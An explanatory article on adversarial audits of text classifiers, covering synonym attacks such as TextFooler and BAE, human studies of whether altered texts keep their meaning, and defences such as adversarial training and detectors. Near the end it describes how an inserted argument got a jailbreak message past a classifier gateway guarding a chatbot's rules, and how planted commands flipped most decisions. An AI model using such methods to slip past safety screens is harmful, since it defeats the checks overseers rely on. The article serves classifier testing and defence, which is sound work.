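# Adversarial attacks as a pre-release audit of text classifiers, and what developers do with the findings

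## What an adversarial audit of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label, usually with a score, to a piece of text. A spam filter, for example, scores each incoming email, and the mail program sends the message to the junk folder if the score is above a cut-off called the decision threshold. Online platforms use classifiers in the same way to find hate speech and misinformation, and companies use them to sort reviews into positive and negative or to route messages to the right department. Classifiers also screen chatbot replies. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank whose chatbot answers questions about balances and credit cards. The bank could be liable if a reply amounted to financial advice, so a classifier checks each reply before the customer sees it.

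In an adversarial audit, the developer of a classifier, or someone working for the developer, tries to make it fail so that its faults can be found and fixed, ideally before release. The auditor usually starts with texts that the classifier labels correctly and changes words or rewrites sentences until the label changes, even though a human reader would still give the original label. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the procedure for finding it, whether automatic or manual, is called an adversarial attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first demonstrations of such attacks against spam filters to 2004.

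### What a test set misses

Developers normally judge a classifier on a held-out test set. They set aside some of their labelled texts, train the classifier on the rest, and measure how often it labels the reserved texts correctly. The result is its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on texts that nobody has altered. But the training and test texts come from the same source, so if a word happens to occur mostly with one label, it does so in both sets, and a classifier that depends on the word still scores well.

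In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), researchers trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. They then applied LIME, a method that removes words from a text at random and uses the changes in the classifier's score to estimate how much each word contributed. The words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023) describes the same exercise with another type of classifier and reports that "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test posts but only twice in the Christian class, so accuracy on that test set could not have exposed the fault.

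To measure the fault's effect, the 2016 researchers collected 819 web pages for each class. The classifier scored 57.3% on these pages, not much better than chance. A second version, trained after someone had removed many of the tell-tale words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but 88.6% on the original test set, lower than the first version. A developer choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore have released the one that did worse on the web pages.

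*Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) finds a similar overlap in data for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It recommends splitting the data so that training and test texts have different distributions. This is sensible, but it works best for regularities that someone has already noticed.

An average score on a test set can also hide a fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a Google language model that developers adapt to many classification tasks. The classifier was right on 91.5% of held-out film reviews that contained a negation, but failed on 84.8% of simple made-up sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Some of that gap may come from the move from films to airlines, but three general-purpose commercial sentiment services also failed on at least 90%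 of the same sentences.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) showed that published attacks, though they look very different from one another, all fit one scheme with four components. It also introduced an open-source toolkit of the same name, built around that scheme. In the paper's example, a BERT-based classifier labels the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

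The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. Here, any wrong label counts as success. A stricter goal function would require a particular wrong label, such as "sport" for a business story.

The transformation generates the candidate changes. Here it replaces a word with one of its neighbours in a word embedding, a table that gives words of similar meaning similar numerical vectors. Other transformations swap adjacent letters, or blank out a word and use a language model to fill the gap.

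The constraints discard candidates that change the text too much. They might require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, and a separate model to rate the two sentences as close in meaning. They are meant to keep the change label-preserving, which means that the correct label stays the same.

The search method determines which candidates to try, and in what order. Trying them all is infeasible because a 20-word sentence with 50 possible substitutes for each word has 51²⁰ variants, or about 10³⁴. TextFooler, the attack behind "Spotless", starts with the words that most influence the score. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones.

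A developer can change one part of an attack and keep the others. DeepWordBug, for example, shares TextFooler's goal and general style of search, but it edits characters and limits how many it may edit. TextAttack offered 16 published attacks in 2020, and its documentation now lists 24. It runs on any classifier that accepts a string and returns scores, so developers can easily test a model that is still in development.

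### Words, sentences and access to the model

A word-level attack replaces, inserts or deletes single words. A sentence-level attack rephrases or writes whole sentences; *Modeling the Attack* (2025) lists paraphrase, changes of tense, and the splitting or merging of sentences. In an example from *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today", which keeps the threat but few of the words. Character-level attacks mostly use typos and look-alike letters, though a spellchecker undoes many of the typos.

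The choice affects what an auditor can learn. When changing a single word flips the label, that word is an obvious place to start looking for the cause. A paraphrase better reflects the variety of what people write, but it changes many things at once, so the auditor has to work out which changes mattered.

Attacks also differ in how much of the model they can use. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and receive labels or scores. With white-box access, the attacker also has the model's internals, including its gradients, which measure how quickly the score would change with a small change to each number in the input. To rank the 20 words of a sentence by influence, a black-box attacker has to delete them one at a time and query the model after each deletion. Gradients give an approximate ranking in one pass, but they are less decisive for text than for images. *A Visual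 Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (Laughlin, Collins and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker can shift a pixel's colour by an invisible amount, but a small step away from one word's vector is unlikely to land on another word. The attacker therefore still has to try real words.

The developer of a commercial classifier always has white-box access to it, though outsiders seldom do. This access lets the developer test the classifier against a worst-case adversary, which Vassilev and colleagues give as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, and that stronger attacks find failures that are more useful for retraining. They are writing about external auditors of AI systems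 in general, who mostly have to ask for white-box access. A developer also has the training data, and can count how often "Posting" occurs with atheism in it.

Developers can also run more queries than a spammer, who risks discovery by sending a live filter thousands of near-identical messages. Developers pay only for computing time. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, a genetic attack that lowers accuracy more than BAE, an established word-level attack, but needs almost twice as many queries. The paper treats the extra queries as a minor matter in offline testing. A greater drawback is that GAversary also changes almost twice as many words, which makes the text's meaning more likely to change.

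More access to a classifier does not guarantee a more damaging attack. Morris and colleagues attacked a small sentiment classifier that was right on 77.3% of unaltered texts. HotFlip, which uses gradients but limits how many words it may change, reduced accuracy to 64.6%. TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's scores, reduced it to 2.2%. The attacks have different constraints, so the figures do not rank the two methods, but they show that the damage depends heavily on what an attack may change.

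### Measuring the damage

Two numbers summarise most attacks. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example.

Suppose a test set has 200 texts and the classifier gets 180 of them right, for a clean accuracy of 90%. The attack skips the 20 texts that the classifier already gets wrong and flips its predictions on 126 of the other 180.

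- Attack success rate: 126 / 180 = 70%
- Accuracy under attack: (180 − 126) / 200 = 54 / 200 = 27%

Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, or 0.90 × 0.30 in this example. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a real run with the same number of texts. A film-review classifier got 157 of 200 right and DeepWordBug flipped 128 of those, so the success rate was 81.5% and accuracy under attack was 14.5%. On average, the attack changed 15.5% of the words and needed about 33 queries for each success.

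Neither figure predicts everyday performance. Accuracy of 27% under attack does not mean that the classifier will mislabel 73% of the messages it receives next week, because the attack was designed to find failures and ordinary users mostly aren't trying to cause them. A better search might also have flipped some of the 54 survivors, which would have lowered accuracy below 27%.

TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from a better search method or just from looser constraints on what counts as the same meaning. A developer who wants to know whether version two of a classifier is more robust than version one should therefore use the same attack and constraints on both.

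### What the auditor is looking for

A spammer needs only one message that gets through, and can then send it repeatedly without caring why it worked. Real attackers often need little effort. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers looked at 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

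An auditor needs to know how far the failures extend and what causes them, so a single sentence whose label changes under attack is only a starting point. The auditor also has to check for errors in the other direction, such as a spam filter blocking a harmless message, which a spammer has no reason to look for.

The findings fall into three kinds:

- A vulnerability is a label-preserving change that flips the label, such as "Perfect" to "Spotless".
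- A spurious feature is a word or pattern that goes with a label in the training data but does not justify it, such as "Posting" for atheism.
- A bias, in the form most relevant to text, is a score that moves only because the text mentions a social group. The BERT classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues tested labelled sentences of the form "I am a black woman" negative, and positive when the adjective was "Asian".

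The kinds overlap. A bias of this sort is often a spurious feature that relates to people, and an attacker can exploit either one.

### The audit cycle

An audit runs as a loop: attack, check that the findings are valid, diagnose them, fix the classifier, attack again.

Auditors check the altered texts before diagnosis because automatic attacks produce a lot of nonsense. In one example on TextAttack's package page, synonym-style replacement turns "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into "What I notable create, I do not understand". The example comes from the toolkit's data-augmentation feature, which adds altered texts to the training data, but attacks use the same kind of replacement. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines an adversarial example as a text that reaches the attack's goal and also satisfies linguistic constraints, so a flipped label is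 not enough on its own.

Some cases are matters of judgement. In one word-level example from *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, a misogynist slur is replaced with "knuckleheads", and the detector no longer reports hate speech. Many human readers would agree with the detector. Laughlin and colleagues built a dashboard for this stage, which lets a person fix clumsy substitutions and then test whether the failure persists.

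Diagnosis means finding out whether a single failure is part of a pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues do this with templates. They turn "I didn't love the food" into a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the object, fill the slots in every combination, and measure the failure rate over the whole set. The fault is general if the classifier fails on all the negations, and probably narrower if it fails on only one.

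The fix depends on the cause. If the classifier relies on a spurious feature, deleting that feature may be enough. In the newsgroup case, crowd workers with no background in machine learning marked words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier, the retrained versions did much better on the web pages. If the cause is a vulnerability, developers usually use adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. When Morris and colleagues trained their small sentiment classifier against TextFooler, accuracy under that attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%.

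The second attack tests whether the repair works beyond the examples that prompted it. Long training against DeepWordBug raised the same classifier's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.5% to 44.7%, but its accuracy under TextFooler reached only 13.4%. A developer who repeated only the first attack would have seen only the 44.7% figure. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. They call for testing with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence.

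Developers can also keep old failures as a regression test, a fixed set of examples they rerun on every new version. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial sentiment services already did something like this, adding new examples to its benchmarks after each round of bugs and fixes. Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team to a session of about five hours with CheckList, their template-based testing method. The team thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many previously unknown bugs in a product that customers were already using. It planned to fix them in the next version. *Robustness Gym* (2021), a toolkit that combines adversarial attacks with three other kinds of test, reports a similar experience with another sentiment-modelling team, whose system lost 18% or more of its performance on some tests.

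## Synonym attacks on BERT classifiers and whether their findings are real errors

TextFooler, the attack that changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", became the standard word-level attack on BERT, and the designers of later attacks compared their results with it. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used it to cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers from above 85% to below 20%. In those figures, every flipped label counts as a classifier error. But other researchers asked people to read altered texts of this kind and found that many had changed in meaning. In those cases, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

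### How TextFooler works

TextFooler first ranks the words of a text by deleting each in turn and recording how far the score for the correct label falls. If F(X) is that score for the text X, the importance of word i is:

I(i) = F(X) − F(X without word i)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

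TextFooler starts with the most important word and looks up as many as 50 neighbours in a word embedding designed to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. It keeps neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A part-of-speech tagger removes candidates of the wrong grammatical type. A sentence encoder, which turns a whole sentence into one vector, then removes candidates that change the sentence's meaning too much.

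Only the surviving candidates go to the classifier. If any of them changes the predicted label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is closest to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier substitution.

Take the review "a charming film with a clever script", with invented scores throughout. The classifier gives it 0.96 for positive, and the deletions produce this ranking:

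| Word deleted | Positive score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| clever | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| script | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| a, with, a | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The attack has now used eight queries, one for the original and seven for the deletions. Suppose "charming" has six neighbours in the embedding. The tagger removes "charm", which is a noun, and the sentence encoder removes "seductive". The attack tries the other four with one query each, and "delightful" scores 0.95, "lovely" 0.94, "enchanting" 0.92 and "quaint" 0.67. None flips the label, so the attack keeps "quaint", which has the lowest score.

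For "clever", three candidates pass the filters. With "quaint" already in place, "ingenious" scores 0.64, "smart" 0.61 and "crafty" 0.42. Because the score for "crafty" is below 0.5, the classifier labels "a quaint film with a crafty script" negative, and the attack stops after 15 queries.

The altered sentence passed all the filters, but it may no longer be a favourable review. Both new words are close in meaning to the ones they replaced but less enthusiastic, and some readers would take the sentence for faint praise or a complaint.

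### What it did to BERT

Jin and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on each of five datasets and attacked each classifier on 1,000 test texts from its dataset. The success rates below are calculated from each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
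| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (film reviews, full length) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News (four news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News (real or fake) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT was sturdier than the models it replaced. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB.

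Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues instead picked words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's accuracy on the one-sentence film reviews fell only to 68.3%. So a few words largely determine the classifier's decision on any given text, and deleting words one at a time is a good way to find them. An auditor can use that ranking even without the substitutions.

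On the fake-news data, TextFooler easily made the classifier label real articles as fake but had much more trouble making it label fake articles as real. Many of the failures there must therefore be false alarms, which an outside attacker would seldom want but a developer should know about. The altered texts also transferred poorly between models. An LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. A stored set of TextFooler outputs is therefore probably a weak test of a different model, and the auditor has to run the attack again.

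### Letting a language model choose the words

A fixed synonym list doesn't account for context. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example that such a list might replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". The BAE attack instead masks the word and has BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks, propose replacements. It can also insert a new word beside an existing one. With replacement alone, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy on the one-sentence film reviews less than TextFooler did (to 44.1%, compared with 30.7%). With both replacement and insertion, BAE lowered it more than TextFooler did (to 19.2%).

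*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible and takes its substitutes from BERT's other top predictions for that position. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could as easily predict "dog" as "cat". A single pass supplies candidates for every word. On IMDB, the attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 13.6% with 1,134.

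CLARE, from *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can merge words as well as replace and insert them. To merge, it masks two neighbouring words with a single blank and fills the blank with one word, so "New York" might become "York".

All three methods can change a sentence's meaning, because a word that fits a blank need not mean the same as the word it replaces. For example, "the food was bad" is as fluent as "the food was good". BAE relies on a sentence encoder to catch such cases, and BERT-Attack uses a synonym dictionary to filter out antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers.

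### What human readers made of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues checked their own altered texts and found few problems. They sampled 100 film-review sentences, and two native speakers gave the altered version the same label as the original in 92% of cases. The judges also rated the similarity of each pair, averaging 0.91 out of 1. But those sentences came from attacks on an LSTM. BERT was harder to fool, so attacks on it needed more changes.

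Several of TextAttack's developers doubted that raters should be asked about similarity. Two sentences that share nearly all their words look similar even if the one changed word reverses the meaning. For example, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, they showed the original and altered texts side by side to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They rated 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset, with ten ratings per example, and the pass mark was an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70.

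A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a shuffled mix of original and altered film reviews attributed 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the originals to a computer.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used further surveys to find how similar two words, and two sentences, had to be before people agreed that the meaning survived, raised the limits to match, and added the grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose to about 4, but the success rate against BERT collapsed:

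| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |

Strict limits also discard good substitutions, so it doesn't follow that seven in eight of the original successes on MR were invalid. TextFooler had flipped one negative review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which looks like a fair swap, but the stricter version could not flip that review. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing only that limit raised success on MR back to 52.9%.

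Finding out how many altered texts really change their label requires people to label them. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to do so. They ran nine word-level attacks against sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using texts of at most 50 words. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and marked each as positive or negative.

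Participants chose the correct label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. People therefore disagree with the dataset about one time in nine even on unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the 28% disagreement on altered texts. Participants also suspected computer involvement in 60.3% of the altered texts, against 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Changing more words made a text more suspicious but did not make participants' labels less accurate, perhaps because one badly chosen word is enough to reverse the meaning of a review.

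The largest collection of human labels suggests a lower rate of real errors among attacks on sentiment classifiers. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) assembled 1.5 million successful attacks on three BERT-type classifiers, using twelve attack methods. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted the label as preserved if the median rating fell on the correct side of the midpoint. Only about 51% of the sentiment texts kept their label, compared with 81% of the abusive comments.

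The two studies tested some of the same attacks, but their results for TextFooler differ sharply. The table shows the share of altered texts that human readers judged to have kept their label.

| Attack | Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews | Asthana and colleagues, film-review phrases | Asthana and colleagues, abusive Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 43% | 74% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | not tested | not tested |
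| BAE | 55.4% | 31% | 79% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | not tested | not tested |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies treated lukewarm texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only two answers, so a participant who found a review neutral had to guess and would be right about half the time. Asthana and colleagues allowed a neutral rating and counted it as a failure to preserve the original label. "A quaint film with a crafty script" might well pass the first test and fail the second. The true figure for TextFooler is likely between the two, and I don't think we can estimate it more exactly from either study.

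The studies agree that the problem is serious for BAE. Asthana and colleagues quote a film review whose writer was "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", the classifier's label changed to positive, and the attack counted this as a success. In another review, "it never manages" became "it still manages". Garg and Ramakrishnan had reported much better figures, with annotators identifying the right sentiment for about 85% of BAE's replacement texts on three datasets, but they used three annotators and 100 samples per dataset. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that most of the attacks it examined fooled the classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the label.

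Abusive comments are more likely to keep their meaning after a synonym swap, perhaps because an insult seldom depends on a single word. One attack changed "moron" to "cretin" in an angry Wikipedia comment and made a few smaller edits, and the classifier's label changed from toxic to non-toxic. The edited comment is still clearly abusive, so this is a real error and a useful one to know about.

### Correcting the success rate

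The valid success rate equals the reported success rate times the share of flips that human readers accept. In the earlier example of a 200-text test set, the classifier got 180 texts right and the attack flipped 126 of them, a reported success rate of 70%. If readers reject half of the flips, 63 remain, and the valid success rate is 35%.

- Valid success rate: 63 / 180 = 35%, where the attack reported 70%
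- Accuracy under valid attacks: (180 − 63) / 200 = 58.5%, where the attack reported 27%

The same calculation gives very different results depending on which human study is used. TextFooler's 86.6% on one-sentence film reviews becomes 74% with the validity figure from Dyrmishi and colleagues, and 37% with the film-review figure from Asthana and colleagues. Both results are rough because the attacked classifiers were different.

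Developers can estimate for themselves what share of flips are valid by reading 100 chosen at random, which takes an afternoon. The estimate is precise enough to decide whether the classifier has a problem. If 50 of the 100 are valid, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%, so a reported success rate of 70% falls to between 28% and 42%.

The corrected rate can still understate how fragile the classifier is. TextFooler stops at the first word that flips the label, even if that word spoils the meaning, so it doesn't test whether another word would have flipped the label and kept the meaning. Some of the 63 rejected texts in the example may have valid adversarial versions that the attack didn't try.

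### When a clumsy text still counts

Critics of synonym attacks often fail to distinguish invalid texts, whose correct label the attack has changed, from unnatural ones, which read as though a machine had tampered with them. An invalid text is not evidence of an error, because the classifier's new label may be correct. But if the correct label is unchanged, the classifier has still made an error, even if the text is unnatural.

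Whether unnatural texts matter depends on who might send them. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing fail if the reader notices something odd, so attacks that produce odd text are no threat in those cases. They add that other uses call for other criteria, and that they don't mean to rank existing attacks as worse than claimed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* describes a case in which odd text still works for the attacker. People who download a pirated PDF know that the uploader altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can read it. Abuse is similar, because a clumsily worded insult still insults its target.

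Developers have another reason to keep clumsy adversarial examples. TextFooler got a classifier to label the review "Great character interaction" as negative by changing "Great" to "Gargantuan". The new wording is unnatural, but most readers would still take it as praise, which suggests that the classifier handles unusual words of approval badly. The auditor can then test this on natural sentences.

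The stricter version of TextFooler also found errors that are clearly real. It changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and a BERT classifier's label went from negative to positive. The plural is slightly odd, but the sentence is as clearly negative as before.

### Fewer queries and automatic judges

TextFooler needs the classifier's scores, but many commercial services return only a label and charge for each call. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for that situation. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, restores as many of the original words as it can, and then uses the remaining queries to improve the text.

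For each improvement, LBA proposes a synonym at one of the changed positions and calculates an acceptance probability before it contacts the classifier. The calculation rests on a target function:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′)

Q measures quality by similarity to the original, the number of changed words, grammar and fluency. A measures how often changes at that position have appeared in earlier successful flips, as a substitute for the scores that the attacker cannot see. LBA sends no query for a candidate it rejects. Guo and colleagues tested LBA on six models, from BERT to GPT-4o, and report that it beat earlier label-only attacks on every measure they used. Developers who can see the scores need it less, but many classifiers are now just prompts to someone else's language model, which may not provide them.

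Raw success rates are still rising too. GAversary, the genetic attack described earlier, reduced one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%. But *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* states that the search places no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning, and it chooses substitutes partly by how well they fit the surrounding words. The same approach produced BAE's "satisfied" reviewer, so people need to check GAversary's altered texts before anyone relies on the 5.8% figure.

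Human checks are slow, and the older automatic substitutes are poor. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that a grammar checker flagged errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people saw new errors in 40.6%. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests, a sentence encoder scored texts with both replacements and insertions as closer to the originals than texts with replacements alone, but human annotators mostly preferred the texts with replacements alone.

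Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to judge whether an edit preserves a text's meaning. Guo and colleagues did this to compare LBA with competing methods. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that return decisions instead of text, uses the most careful procedure. One language model votes several times on whether the correct answer stays the same after an edit. If the edited text makes any tested model answer wrongly, the judge rechecks it under stricter rules, and the researchers discard it only if a model from another company confirms the judge's decision to reject it.

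This judge accepted 69% of the synonym edits and 93% of the sentence paraphrases. In one attack, which added wrong options that closely resembled the right one, the judge's review cut the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%. Most of that attack's apparent successes before the review were mistakes by the attacker. A language-model judge can also miss some kinds of error, so a developer who uses one should still read a sample of its verdicts.

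### Do newer models resist synonym attacks?

Hu and colleagues mainly attacked Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. Jev takes a text and a question and returns the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a level on a scale. In effect, it is a text classifier whose user writes the labels. They allowed the synonym attack up to 256 queries per question and counted only valid edits to questions that Jev had answered correctly.

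Replacing words with synonyms flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. The effect is small but real, since identical repeat requests went wrong only 0.17% of the time. Paraphrases flipped 8.0% of correct decisions, and character edits flipped 24.1%. On eight open models, the same synonym edits flipped between 3.2% and 10.4% of correct decisions. These figures are lower bounds because the researchers searched for edits that fooled Jev and didn't repeat the search for the open models.

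I would be cautious about treating the gap between these figures and TextFooler's 80% to 93% on BERT as a large improvement. Under the stricter limits on meaning, TextFooler's success on BERT's review datasets had already fallen to between 5% and 14%, about the same as for Jev. The tasks and filters differ too much for a direct comparison, but part of the apparent gain plainly comes from better checking of the edits. Jev's own stable answers also supplied most of the benchmark's reference labels, which may have favoured questions on which its decisions are hard to change.

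A classifier that resists synonym attacks may still be vulnerable to other changes, so an audit that uses only synonyms can miss its worst weakness. When Hu and colleagues inserted a plausible but faulty argument for a wrong answer, 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions flipped. A planted command to return a particular answer flipped 92.0%. They also tested an inserted argument on a working gateway that uses Jev to block attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. The gateway rejects any message that scores 2 or more out of 3. A well-known message of this kind scored 2.5, but with the argument added it scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials.

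### Catching substitutions at run time

Developers usually repair a classifier by retraining it on adversarial examples, but they can also leave it unchanged and screen its inputs, for example with a second model that detects tampering. Asthana and colleagues trained such detectors on their collection of attacks, using the text itself, measures of its fluency, and the internal activity of the attacked classifier. The best detector for each dataset and classifier was right 88% to 97% of the time, on data that gave equal weight to altered and clean texts. A detector that used only the text was slightly less accurate, at 86% to 94%.

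Detectors with those figures could still raise mostly false alarms in a live system, where attacks are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are attacks and that the detector is right 92% of the time on both attacks and ordinary messages. It catches 92 of the 100 attacks but also flags 792 of the 9,900 ordinary messages, so about nine in ten of its alarms are false. The test also made detection easier, because the detectors had trained on the same attack methods used in the test, and those methods included crude misspellings as well as synonyms.

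Human reviewers might not do better. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people caught 60% of altered texts and wrongly suspected that 21% of clean ones had been altered.

Another option is to undo the substitution. Asthana and colleagues point out that a system that could locate the altered words could repair the text, but they tested only whether an attack had taken place and which one it was. Human participants who knew exactly how many words had changed still identified only 52% of them. Mozes and colleagues (2021) use word frequency instead, which doesn't require finding the altered word. Attacks often use rare synonyms, so their method replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's score changes sharply. This requires classifying each changed text a second time, and it also replaces rare words that honest users chose on purpose.

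The simplest measure is to act only on confident decisions and send the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues tested this on Jev with a confidence cut-off of 0.8, across all their attacks, using questions that it had originally answered correctly and confidently. Under attack, 41.3% of the decisions fell below the cut-off and needed a human reviewer, and 23.5% of the rest were wrong. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 reduced this error rate to 7.9%, but left only 37.7% of the decisions automated.

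## MIT's audit of classifiers one word at a time

The bank that screens its chatbot's replies for financial advice is an example from research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers examined the output of three synonym attacks, TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, and found that many of the adversarial examples differed from the original by one word. On film reviews, 66% of CLARE's successful examples did. The same words also recurred. For example, inserting "online" into business stories repeatedly led a classifier to label them as technology news.

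In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) built an audit on this observation. They estimate how many texts each word can get the classifier to label differently, attack the classifier with the words that change the most labels, and retrain it on texts with one word changed. The attack and the defence come from Lei Xu's 2023 MIT thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*. *Expert Systems* published the final version of the paper in July 2025.

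The table shows how the three earlier attacks performed against two BERT classifiers, one that sorts news stories into four topics and one that labels film reviews positive or negative.

| Attack | News: success rate | News: successes with one word changed | Reviews: success rate | Reviews: successes with one word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
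| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

TextFooler's rate on news is well below the 86.7% that Jin and colleagues reported, probably because Xu and colleagues counted an altered text only if its similarity to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, was above 0.8. Chandler writes that most of the successful changes were to a single word. In the table, that is true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but of none of the three attacks on news.

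### Two measures, κ and ρ

Xu and colleagues start with the texts that the classifier labels correctly. To test a word on a text, they put it in place of the text's first word, then its second, and so on to the end. If any of the resulting sentences gets a wrong label, the word can flip that text. They define two measures from this test:

- κ(w), the single-word flip capability of the word w, is the share of texts that w can flip.
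- ρ, the classifier's robustness to single-word changes, is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the text.

Here is an invented example with four news texts and a vocabulary of three words.

| Text and correct topic | "Linux" | "coach" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the airline rose sharply (business) | flips | no flip | no flip |
| The bank cut its growth forecast (business) | flips | no flip | no flip |
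| Ministers met to discuss the border (world) | flips | no flip | no flip |
| The senator resigned after the vote (world) | no flip | flips | no flip |
| **κ** | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Four of the 12 pairs flip and eight don't, so ρ is 8/12, or 2/3. The κ values give the same answer. Their mean is (3/4 + 1/4 + 0) / 3 = 1/3, and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

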